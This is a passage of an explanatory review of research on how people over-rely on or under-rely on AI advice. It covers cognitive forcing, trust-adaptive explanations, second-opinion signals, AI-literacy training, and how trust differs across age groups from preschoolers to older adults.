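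Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, people using the ordinary designs followed it 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. With cognitive forcing, they followed it 48% of the time and picked the right ingredient 27% of the time. People who worked without AI were right on the same meals 49% of the time, so wrong advice made people much less accurate even with cognitive forcing.

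Forcing did not improve performance overall, apparently because losses on correct suggestions nearly cancelled the gains on wrong ones. Across all meals, people identified the ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% with the ordinary designs. If a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the suggestion was correct.

People rated the designs that forced them to think as more complex. Those who trusted or liked a design more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose a design by user ratings might well pick the one that left people least able to catch the AI's errors.

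The benefit may also depend on how much people enjoy effortful thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct answers from 2% to 11% among people with a high need for cognition. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts on the simpler task of finding the ingredient.

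Cognitive forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can add mental load and make people do worse.

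A pause helps people judge advice only if they know something about the subject. Participants in the meal experiment knew enough about food to find the right ingredient on their own about half the time. The woman with the headache lacks that kind of knowledge, though a pause might give her time to decide to phone someone.

### Adjusting the aid to the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason intervened only when a person's trust was very low or very high. In their experiments, laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed invented patients. Each person worked through 30 problems in a judge-advisor procedure, and the AI's answers came with a confidence percentage. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

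When trust was below 5, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. The researchers added the under-reliance and over-reliance rates together to get a score for total inappropriate reliance, which also measures discrimination in a simple way:

total inappropriate reliance = 1 − (share of right advice followed − share of wrong advice followed)

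The total falls only if the gap between following right and wrong advice widens. An aid that increased rejection of right and wrong advice by the same amount would leave it unchanged. Supporting explanations reduced the total by 9% to 38% at moments of low trust, depending on the task, and the counter-explanations reduced it by 19% to 36% at moments of high trust. The often-quoted 38% is therefore the best result at moments of low trust and does not apply to all decisions.

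Timing mattered. Showing supporting explanations on every problem made doctors less accurate, and counter-explanations were less useful when people always saw them. For laypeople, a 10-second pause after the advice also reduced over-reliance when trust was high, but showing "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the advice did not help when trust was low. People who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so the wait might account for part of the explanation's effect.

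The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, but trust then developed differently from person to person, and an intervention could change who later reported low or high trust. The moments of low trust in one group may therefore involve different people and problems from those in another, which makes these comparisons less reliable. With 20 or 30 people in each group, a few distrustful participants could also have a large influence on the results.

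The same approach seemed to work with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B. When trust was below 5 or above 8, total inappropriate reliance was 83.5% with ordinary advice and 68.2% with adjusted explanations. By the formula, people followed right advice more often than wrong advice by 16.5 percentage points with ordinary advice and by 31.8 points with adjusted explanations.

This would be hard to do in a deployed chatbot, because the user's level of trust is unknown. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of each session. They measured how well each method detected low and high trust with an F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases detected. No method scored above 0.5 out of a possible 1. Several of the methods also used the AI's recent accuracy, which is seldom known in everyday use.

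The chatbot could ask for a trust rating, but few users would want to give one after every reply. In the experiments, people also gave their ratings just after learning whether the AI was right. Without that feedback, ratings might be a poorer guide to when someone needs help. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted false information in a model's responses, measured how much of it reached people's final work, and looked for patterns of over-reliance in their actions rather than their ratings. If such patterns hold outside the experiment, an assistant could interrupt only the users who need it.

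An assistant that is far more accurate than the user could talk her out of good advice if it argued against its own answers whenever her trust was high. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest considering whether trust fits the assistant's accuracy, not just whether it is high. They also warn that a company could use estimates of trust to manipulate people, and recommend telling users that the assistant is estimating their trust.

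### Second opinions from other models

Other models can supply information about a particular answer. In June 2026, Qazi's team reported a second trial, which tested a two-part aid with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. One part, the anchor, gave the model's accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test cases). The other was a traffic light for each case, derived from three other models. The aid produced a gain of 7.6 points.

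The benchmark figure and the traffic light should affect reliance differently. The benchmark figure can correct a physician's general idea of how good the model is, but it is the same for every case, so it mainly affects the criterion. The traffic light can differ between right and wrong answers, so it can improve discrimination. The overall gain can't show how much each contributed.

The value of the light depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose an assistant gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the light turns green when the other models agree with it. They agree with 81 of the right answers. The table shows what happens if they also agree with 1, 5 or 9 of the 10 wrong answers.

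| Wrong answers the other models share | Green lights | Share of green-lit answers that are wrong | Share of the rest that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 82 | 1% | 50% |
| 5 of 10 | 86 | 6% | 36% |
| 9 of 10 | 90 | 10% | 10% |

In the first case, a user who checked only the 18 answers without a green light could catch nine of the ten errors. In the last case, the light contains no information, so she would do as well checking ten answers at random. If the green lights also stopped her from checking answers she would otherwise have doubted, she would be worse off than without them.

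Models trained on similar text could easily share an error that many web pages repeat, so agreement between them would partly measure how common a claim is. Yazan's experiment included a plausible example, a question about animals recognising themselves in mirrors.

Srinivasan and Thomason's test with Llama had a stricter version of this problem. The system generated ten answers to each question and used the majority answer. It took its counter-explanations from the answers that differed from the majority, so if all ten contained the same mistake, a trusting user saw no argument against it. A different model is a better source of a second opinion than another sample from the same model. A pharmacist or a drug leaflet is probably better still, because they are less likely to repeat the chatbot's mistake.

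### Training

Training comes before the conversation, so it can't mark a particular answer as doubtful. It could still improve discrimination by teaching people what errors look like or how to test an answer. Qazi's first trial can't show whether the 20-hour course helped, because the trial had no untrained group.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned some high-school seniors to read a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations that were wrong half the time. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations. The text did not significantly reduce that share, but it made students ignore more of the correct recommendations. A general lesson about fallibility can evidently lower trust without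 helping people spot errors.

A longer, more practical course had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils, mostly aged 13 to 15. Some had attended a two-hour workshop where they practised judging whether a prompt was likely to get a good answer, evaluating the response and deciding what to ask next. Two days later, all the pupils worked on science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and half of the prompts left out important information, as the woman might leave out the warfarin.

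When pupils from the workshop accepted an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and scored slightly higher on the problems (11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3). They were not detectably better at telling complete from incomplete prompts (d′ was 0.53, compared with 0.28). Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on a flaw once they had noticed it.

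The groups were school classes, not randomly assigned individuals, so the workshop pupils may have been better at science to begin with. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The study also can't show whether the habits lasted beyond two days.

Training can also teach people which questions to avoid asking a chatbot. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, by Ayre, Taba and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of a short animation and a set of images with Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Both lowered trust and made people less willing to ask ChatGPT higher-risk health questions, with no detectable effect on lower-risk ones. This is more selective than general suspicion, and it might have led the woman with the headache to go straight to a pharmacist. But the trial mainly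 measured people's intentions, and avoiding a type of question doesn't help anyone judge the answers to it.

Better scores on a test of AI knowledge are even weaker evidence. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played the training of a language model scored higher on an AI-literacy scale than a control group, but did not rate themselves detectably better at recognising when an AI was trying to persuade them. People who know more about AI may also be more overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people with more AI literacy overestimated their performance with ChatGPT by more than others did. That study did not test training, so it can't show that learning about AI made them overconfident.

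Medical students also had difficulty recognising when AI had misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 students heard a lecture on AI's limits, then diagnosed a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did, so they noticed that it had changed their minds but apparently not whether it had helped. All the students heard the lecture, so its effect is unknown.

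### Which aids improve discrimination

Some of the aids can be compared by how much more often people followed right or helpful advice than wrong or harmful advice. A larger difference means people were better at telling good advice from bad.

| Aid and task | Gap without the aid | Gap with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer, law-school questions | 10 points | 27 points |
| Disclaimer, beans | 6 points | 13 points |
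| Highlighted words, law-school questions | 10 points | 14 points |
| Final answer left out, law-school questions | 10 points | 21 points |
| Explanations adjusted to trust, science questions | 17 points | 32 points |

The highlighted words, like the red shading in Villavicencio's experiment, relied on word probabilities, which are a weak signal, so the disclaimer's apparent lead over them does not show that generic warnings are better than specific ones. The figures for adjusted explanations come only from moments of very low or high trust, which the researchers could identify because people reported their trust. Pauses reduced over-reliance in the meal experiment but did not change overall accuracy. The short text that Puppart and Aru tested seems to have made people more suspicious without making them more discerning.

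A warning can also contain the missing information. Denecke and Gabarron recommend replacing generic disclaimers with warnings that address the user's symptom and give a clear next step, such as calling an ambulance for chest pain. For the woman with the headache, a useful warning would be that ibuprofen can cause serious bleeding in people who take blood thinners, and that she should ask a pharmacist first. She could act on that even if the chatbot hadn't asked what else she was taking.

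## How trust and reliance differ by age

Most of the experiments described so far, including those in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested students or adults recruited online. If the woman with the headache is 70, she may respond to a chatbot differently from these participants, and so may a 14-year-old grandson who asks it about his homework.

A claim that older people trust AI more (or less) than younger people could be about their general attitude toward AI, how easily a chatbot changes their minds, how well they tell its right answers from its wrong ones, or how much an error lowers their trust. An age group can score high on one of these and low on another, so studies that seem to contradict each other have often measured different things.

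### Average trust

*Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,485 US adults from four generations. Each participant put 20 prepared questions to a scripted system that resembled a language model. The questions covered cooking, careers, travel, health and medicines (for example, whether someone already taking Tylenol should take Topamax). Participants rated how accurate each answer was and, at the end, how trustworthy the system was.

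The table compares each generation with the average of all four. An odds ratio above 1 means the group was more likely than average to give a higher rating.

| Generation | Age | Trustworthiness of the system | Accuracy of its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation Z | 18–26 | Lower (0.64) | Lower (0.76) |
| Millennials | 27–42 | No detectable difference | Higher (1.38) |
| Generation X | 43–57 | Higher (1.24) | Higher (1.20) |
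| Baby Boomers | 58–77 | No detectable difference | Lower (0.80) |

Generation Z trusted the system least, but trust did not rise steadily with age. Baby Boomers also rated the answers as less accurate than average, although they found the system about as trustworthy as everyone else did. A study comparing only students with pensioners, as research on ageing often does, would have missed the higher accuracy ratings from the generations in between.

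Cohn and colleagues measured the level of trust but not its calibration, because every answer was accurate as far as the researchers knew. (An earlier abstract, *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), described the research as being about calibration.) The low ratings from Generation Z and the Baby Boomers mean that they undervalued good answers. Their scepticism could be useful if they would have rated wrong answers even lower, but the study can't show whether they would have.

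Polls find that many older adults distrust AI-generated information. In early 2024, the University of Michigan's National Poll on Healthy Aging surveyed a national sample of people aged 50 and over. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Older adults don’t trust AI-generated health information*, 74% of the 3,379 respondents had little or no trust in health information generated by AI. A year later, the poll asked about AI-generated information in general, and 46% had little or no trust in it. Trust may have risen in between, but people may also be warier about health than about other subjects. Since the poll covers only people aged 50 and over, it can't show whether they trust AI less than younger people do.

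UMSI News' *Older adults and AI* (2025) reports that 55% of people over 50 had used an AI system they could speak or type to, and that 14% had used AI to get health information.

Other studies found no age difference in average trust. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) gave a trust questionnaire to 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83, and found no detectable difference between the two groups' scores. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* (Rovira, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) found no overall difference in trust in self-driving cars, and Denecke and Gabarron found no detectable effect of age in their survey on medical advice. The earlier research that Cohn and colleagues review is mixed. In one study, people aged 13 to 24 trusted voice assistants more than people aged 40 to 60 did. In another,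 people with an average age of 72 trusted a virtual clinician more than 18-year-olds did.

Age had a clearer effect on which answers people said they would check. In Cohn's study, older participants were more likely than younger ones to say they would check an answer about medicines or health against another source, and less likely to say so for cooking, travel or careers. Cohn and colleagues suggest that mistakes about medicines seem riskier to people who take several. This habit would make sense for a 70-year-old woman on warfarin, because it directs her effort to the answers that could hurt her most. But participants reported only what they would do, their intentions varied with the subject of the question, and they were given no wrong answers to identify.

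### How easily a chatbot changes people's minds

Tamura and colleagues tested whether a language model could change people's minds about two moral dilemmas. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

Participants rated the sacrifice from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate). They then watched a video of ChatGPT (GPT-4o) generating an argument against their answer. They read the argument aloud and rated the sacrifice again.

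In the switch dilemma, 39% of older adults and 23% of younger adults reversed their judgement, moving from one side of the scale to the other. In the footbridge dilemma, 41% and 32% did. Across both dilemmas, older adults reversed about 40% of their judgements and younger adults about 28%, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Older adults moved significantly further along the scale than younger adults in the switch dilemma, but not in the footbridge dilemma.

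General trust in AI doesn't explain the difference, because the two groups reported similar levels of it and it did not predict who would reverse a judgement. People were more likely to reverse their judgement when they found a dilemma difficult and, in the switch dilemma, when they felt less sure of their first answer. But the older adults had been surer of their first answers than the younger ones, which should have made them less likely to reverse them.

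Tamura and colleagues suggest that older people may use the model to reduce mental effort, much as they might use a written reminder to spare their memory. All participants had taken the WAIS-IV, a standard intelligence test with ten core parts. In the footbridge dilemma, where older and younger adults moved about equally far, older adults who reversed their judgement scored significantly lower on nine of the ten parts than those who kept it. In the switch dilemma, where older adults moved further than younger adults, the scores did not distinguish older adults who reversed their judgement from those who kept it.

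Experience is another possible explanation. Of the younger adults, 84% had used a language model before, compared with 12% of the older ones. Most of the older group may have been seeing a model compose an argument for the first time when they watched the video, and some may have mistaken its fluency for authority. Tamura and colleagues included age and experience in the same analysis, and in the switch dilemma age still predicted reversals while experience did not. But only nine younger adults had never used a model and only nine older adults had used one, so the analysis relied on just 18 people to separate the effects of age and experience.

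The study also had no group that read a person's argument or answered twice without reading one. Older adults might change their answers more after any well-organised argument, particularly when an experimenter has just reminded them of their first answer. Because the dilemmas have no correct answer, a reversal doesn't count as over-reliance, and someone who changes her mind after noticing a consideration she had missed may be reasoning well.

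In at least one experiment, reported in *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, people instead became less likely to rely on an AI's advice as they got older, by 0.36 percentage points for each year of age. If that trend held across adulthood, a 70-year-old would be 18 percentage points less likely to rely on the advice than a 20-year-old. Tamura's participants had to read out a whole case against their own answer, which may affect people differently from ordinary advice. Present evidence doesn't justify assuming that older users are easier to sway.

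### Telling right advice from wrong

A study can compare how well different age groups tell right advice from wrong only if it shows each group both kinds. Suppose younger users follow 70% of an assistant's right answers and older users follow 80%. If the younger group also follows 30% of the wrong answers and the older group 40%, their scores on d′, a measure of how well they tell the two apart, are 1.05 and 1.10. The groups are about equally good at it, and the older users accept more answers of both kinds. But if the older group follows 70% of the wrong answers, its d′ is only 0.32. A study that showed only right answers would get the same result in both cases.

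Very little research on chatbots meets this condition for older adults. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) found that older participants were more sceptical than younger ones of persuasive explanations for wrong answers. *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, Yarza Navarro-Schär's article for the MIT AgeLab, calls it an open question how overtrust and undertrust vary with age, and whether older users need different aids. People's estimates of their own ability are a poor substitute for a test. MLO's *Most older adults don’t trust AI-generated health information* reports that 20% of people over 50 had little or no confidence that they could spot false health information, but the other 80% may be no better at it.

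Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, tested an aid in a randomised trial with 200 Chinese adults aged 60 and over. Participants looked at screenshots of two chatbot answers, one about a travel or service decision and the other about poor sleep and daytime tiredness. Half saw only the question and answer. The other half also saw source labels and a short note warning that the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for them and recommending that they check it.

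The labels and note raised people's intention to check the answers from 4.41 to 4.72 out of 7. They had no detectable effect on people's intention to follow the advice, and slightly lowered the perceived trustworthiness of the answers, from 5.39 to 5.20. People understood the answers equally well in both groups and did not find them harder to read. When Yu and colleagues offered everyone an optional panel of source information, 42% of those who had seen the labels and note opened it, compared with 27% of the others. After statistical adjustment, this difference could be due to chance.

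Yu and colleagues also report that trust calibration improved, based on an index that they devised:

index = standardised intention to rely − standardised intention to check

A lower score is meant to indicate a lower risk of over-reliance, and the safety cues reduced it by about 0.6. Roughly four-fifths of that reduction came from the stronger intention to check. But neither of the two answers was wrong, so nobody could show better calibration in the usual sense. A person who planned to check every answer, regardless of its quality, would get an excellent score. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the index as exploratory.

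The source labels in the trial had names such as "authoritative source A" and did not refer to any document used for the answer. If a real chatbot displayed labels like these, users could mistake them for evidence. The labels appeared with a warning, so their separate effect is unknown. The trial suggests that simple cues can work for older people, including those with limited digital skills. It had no younger participants, so it does not show whether older people need different cues from anyone else.

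### Adjusting trust after a failure

Research on automation gives more reason to expect age differences in how people respond to errors. Rovira and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which older adults tended to rely too much on imperfect automation and suffered more from its mistakes. One proposed cause is a decline in working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. People with less working memory may find it harder to notice errors, keep track of how often the machine has failed, and think of an alternative when it fails.

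A chatbot makes errors somewhat easier to track, since earlier answers stay on the screen and the user can reread them. But nobody can hold errors in working memory for weeks, so a user who asks one question a week would have to rely on long-term memory or write them down.

Opinion surveys give a different impression from those experiments. In one that Rovira and colleagues cite, 41% of older adults said they would be very concerned about riding in fully self-driving vehicles if no others were available, compared with 21% of younger adults. People can evidently distrust a technology they have never used and still rely too much on a simpler version of it.

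Rovira and colleagues had 86 younger and 52 older adults read eight short stories about a driver with a self-driving car. The car worked correctly in half of the stories and failed in the other half. In one failure, it drove through a road closure because it could not detect a small orange cone. After each story, participants rated how much they would trust the car in that situation.

In one study, younger adults lowered their trust more than older adults did when the car failed. This difference was statistically significant, but the gap between the age groups for the failures alone fell just short of significance (p = 0.057). The "younger" group included people aged 18 to 51. Participants only read about the failures, each in a separate story, so the study shows more about how people judge a described error than about how they learn from an assistant's track record.

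How far trust should fall depends on how often the machine fails, so a larger fall isn't always better calibrated. Rovira's stories gave no long-run failure rate, so neither age group's reaction was clearly correct.

### Children and teenagers

Children seem to start with a good deal of trust in conversational AI. In *Ask Me Anything* (2025), pupils who tried a chatbot that answered questions about astronomy, shoes and dinosaurs called it "smart" and generally trusted its answers. Some tested it with questions they could already answer, which is a sensible way to learn how accurate an assistant is without outside feedback, at least on subjects the child knows.

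Adolescents can be selective about what they trust AI to do. In *From Efficiency to Meaning* (2026), a study of AI for managing health, they trusted it with finding information and with everyday routines, but not with fully arranging their lives. Some also had misconceptions about how AI works, so even selective users may be choosing what to trust for the wrong reasons.

Even preschoolers consider a machine's past accuracy when deciding whether to trust it. Li and Yow (2024) showed 120 Singaporean children aged 3 to 5 a robot or an adult naming familiar objects, either correctly or incorrectly, and then tested whether the children would accept the same informant's names for new objects. The children trusted accurate robots about as much as accurate people. The younger children trusted inaccurate robots less than inaccurate people, while the older ones distrusted both about equally.

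Two more recent studies broadly agree that children use accuracy to decide whom to trust, but that it does not always matter most to them. In *Living in a digital ecology* (2025), children aged 3 and 4 trusted or distrusted voice assistants and robots according to how accurate they had been, but kept trusting people who had been wrong. Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026), in *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, found that three-year-olds noticed accuracy but hesitated to choose a competent robot over an incompetent human, whereas five-year-olds put accuracy first.

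A three-year-old who hears a ball called a shoe can spot the mistake without help, but young children have more trouble judging explanations. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, children aged 4 to 6 trusted a voice assistant's explanations whether or not they were circular. A circular explanation only restates what it is meant to explain, like saying that it rains because water falls from the sky.

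*School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few studies to compare children and adults directly. In it, 168 children aged 4 to 7 and 168 adults played a game of guessing the names of unfamiliar objects. In each of eight rounds, a robot or human partner suggested one of three invented names, the player chose one, and the game showed whether the choice was right. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four.

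The older children trusted their robot partner less than the younger children and the adults did, and became even more sceptical after it made errors. After each error, the robot either admitted a mistake, admitted it and apologised, or said it had given the wrong name on purpose. Trust fell fastest when the errors were deliberate, but only children, especially the older ones, rejected the robot's help outright. Older children trusted the robot for longer when it apologised, although apologising did not make its next answer any better.

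The children's scepticism suited this game. If one of the other two names was right whenever the partner was wrong, a player who always followed the partner would score 4 out of 8, while one who stopped at the first error and then guessed between the other two names would average 5.5. The same habit would work badly with an assistant that makes one mistake in twenty. Because the names were invented, players couldn't judge a suggestion by its content. They could learn only when to stop following the partner, so the game can't show whether children are better than adults at spotting an individual wrong answer.

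Rocha (2026), in *Calling for Backup*, studied 59 children aged 8 to 10 whose robot failed three times in a row to understand them. The children rephrased their requests, became frustrated and sometimes ignored it or went to find an adult, but the errors did not change how they saw the robot. This kind of failure is obvious, so the children knew when to look for help.

Teenagers can also blame themselves for a chatbot's errors. In interviews for *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), many Chinese middle-school students attributed wrong answers to how they had asked and tried again with new wording. Rewording sometimes helps, particularly if the question left something out. But a user who blames herself for every error won't trust the chatbot any less, even if she notices them all.

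Few experiments test whether teenagers can tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, and those described earlier had no adults for comparison. In a study by Abdelghani and colleagues, described by Clerc and colleagues, middle-school students with access to ChatGPT produced deep and accurate explanations in only about half of their science tasks. Students who felt more positive about AI were worse at telling a good prompt from an incomplete one. Some studies of adults similarly link trust to poorer judgement, so this pattern may have little to do with age.

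### Separating age from everything that comes with it

Studies use "older" to describe very different people. A 55-year-old counts as an older adult in the Michigan poll, where most respondents distrusted AI health information. In Cohn's study, the same person belongs to Generation X, the group that found the system most trustworthy. That person would be too old for one of Tamura's groups and too young for the other. Cohn and colleagues also cite a comparison of older and younger adults that included no one over 64. Such results are weak evidence about people in their eighties, who also fall outside Cohn's sample.

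How researchers recruit older people can hide the age differences they are looking for. Two-thirds of Yu's participants completed the survey on their own, and the rest needed help from a relative or an interviewer. An online experiment would probably have lost many of those who needed help and kept the people most at ease with computers. Rovira's older group averaged 26.3 out of 30 on a test of computer proficiency, close to the younger group's 28.7. Tamura's older group had an average IQ of 116 for their age, and none had a history of dementia. If weaker cognitive functioning makes people easier to persuade, studies of healthy volunteers like these will underestimate the effect.

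Cohort differences are harder to deal with than recruitment. Today's 22-year-olds are younger than today's 70-year-olds, but they also grew up with the internet. Cohn and colleagues tried to separate the two by testing whether generation or age in years fitted each rating better. Generation was the better fit for accuracy ratings, and age was the better fit for people's intentions to check. But when everyone answers at about the same time, a generation is only a band of ages. The better fit for generation shows that accuracy ratings don't change in a straight line with age, and a difference in upbringing is one possible reason.

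Experience with chatbots is easier to study than age or cohort because researchers can change it within a few weeks. They could recruit older people who have never used a chatbot, give half of them a month of practice with feedback on the chatbot's errors, and then test everyone with a mixture of right and wrong advice. Comparing the trained group with younger people given the same practice would show how much of the age difference remained. To separate the effects of age and cohort, researchers would have to repeat the tests over many years, during which the chatbots would change.
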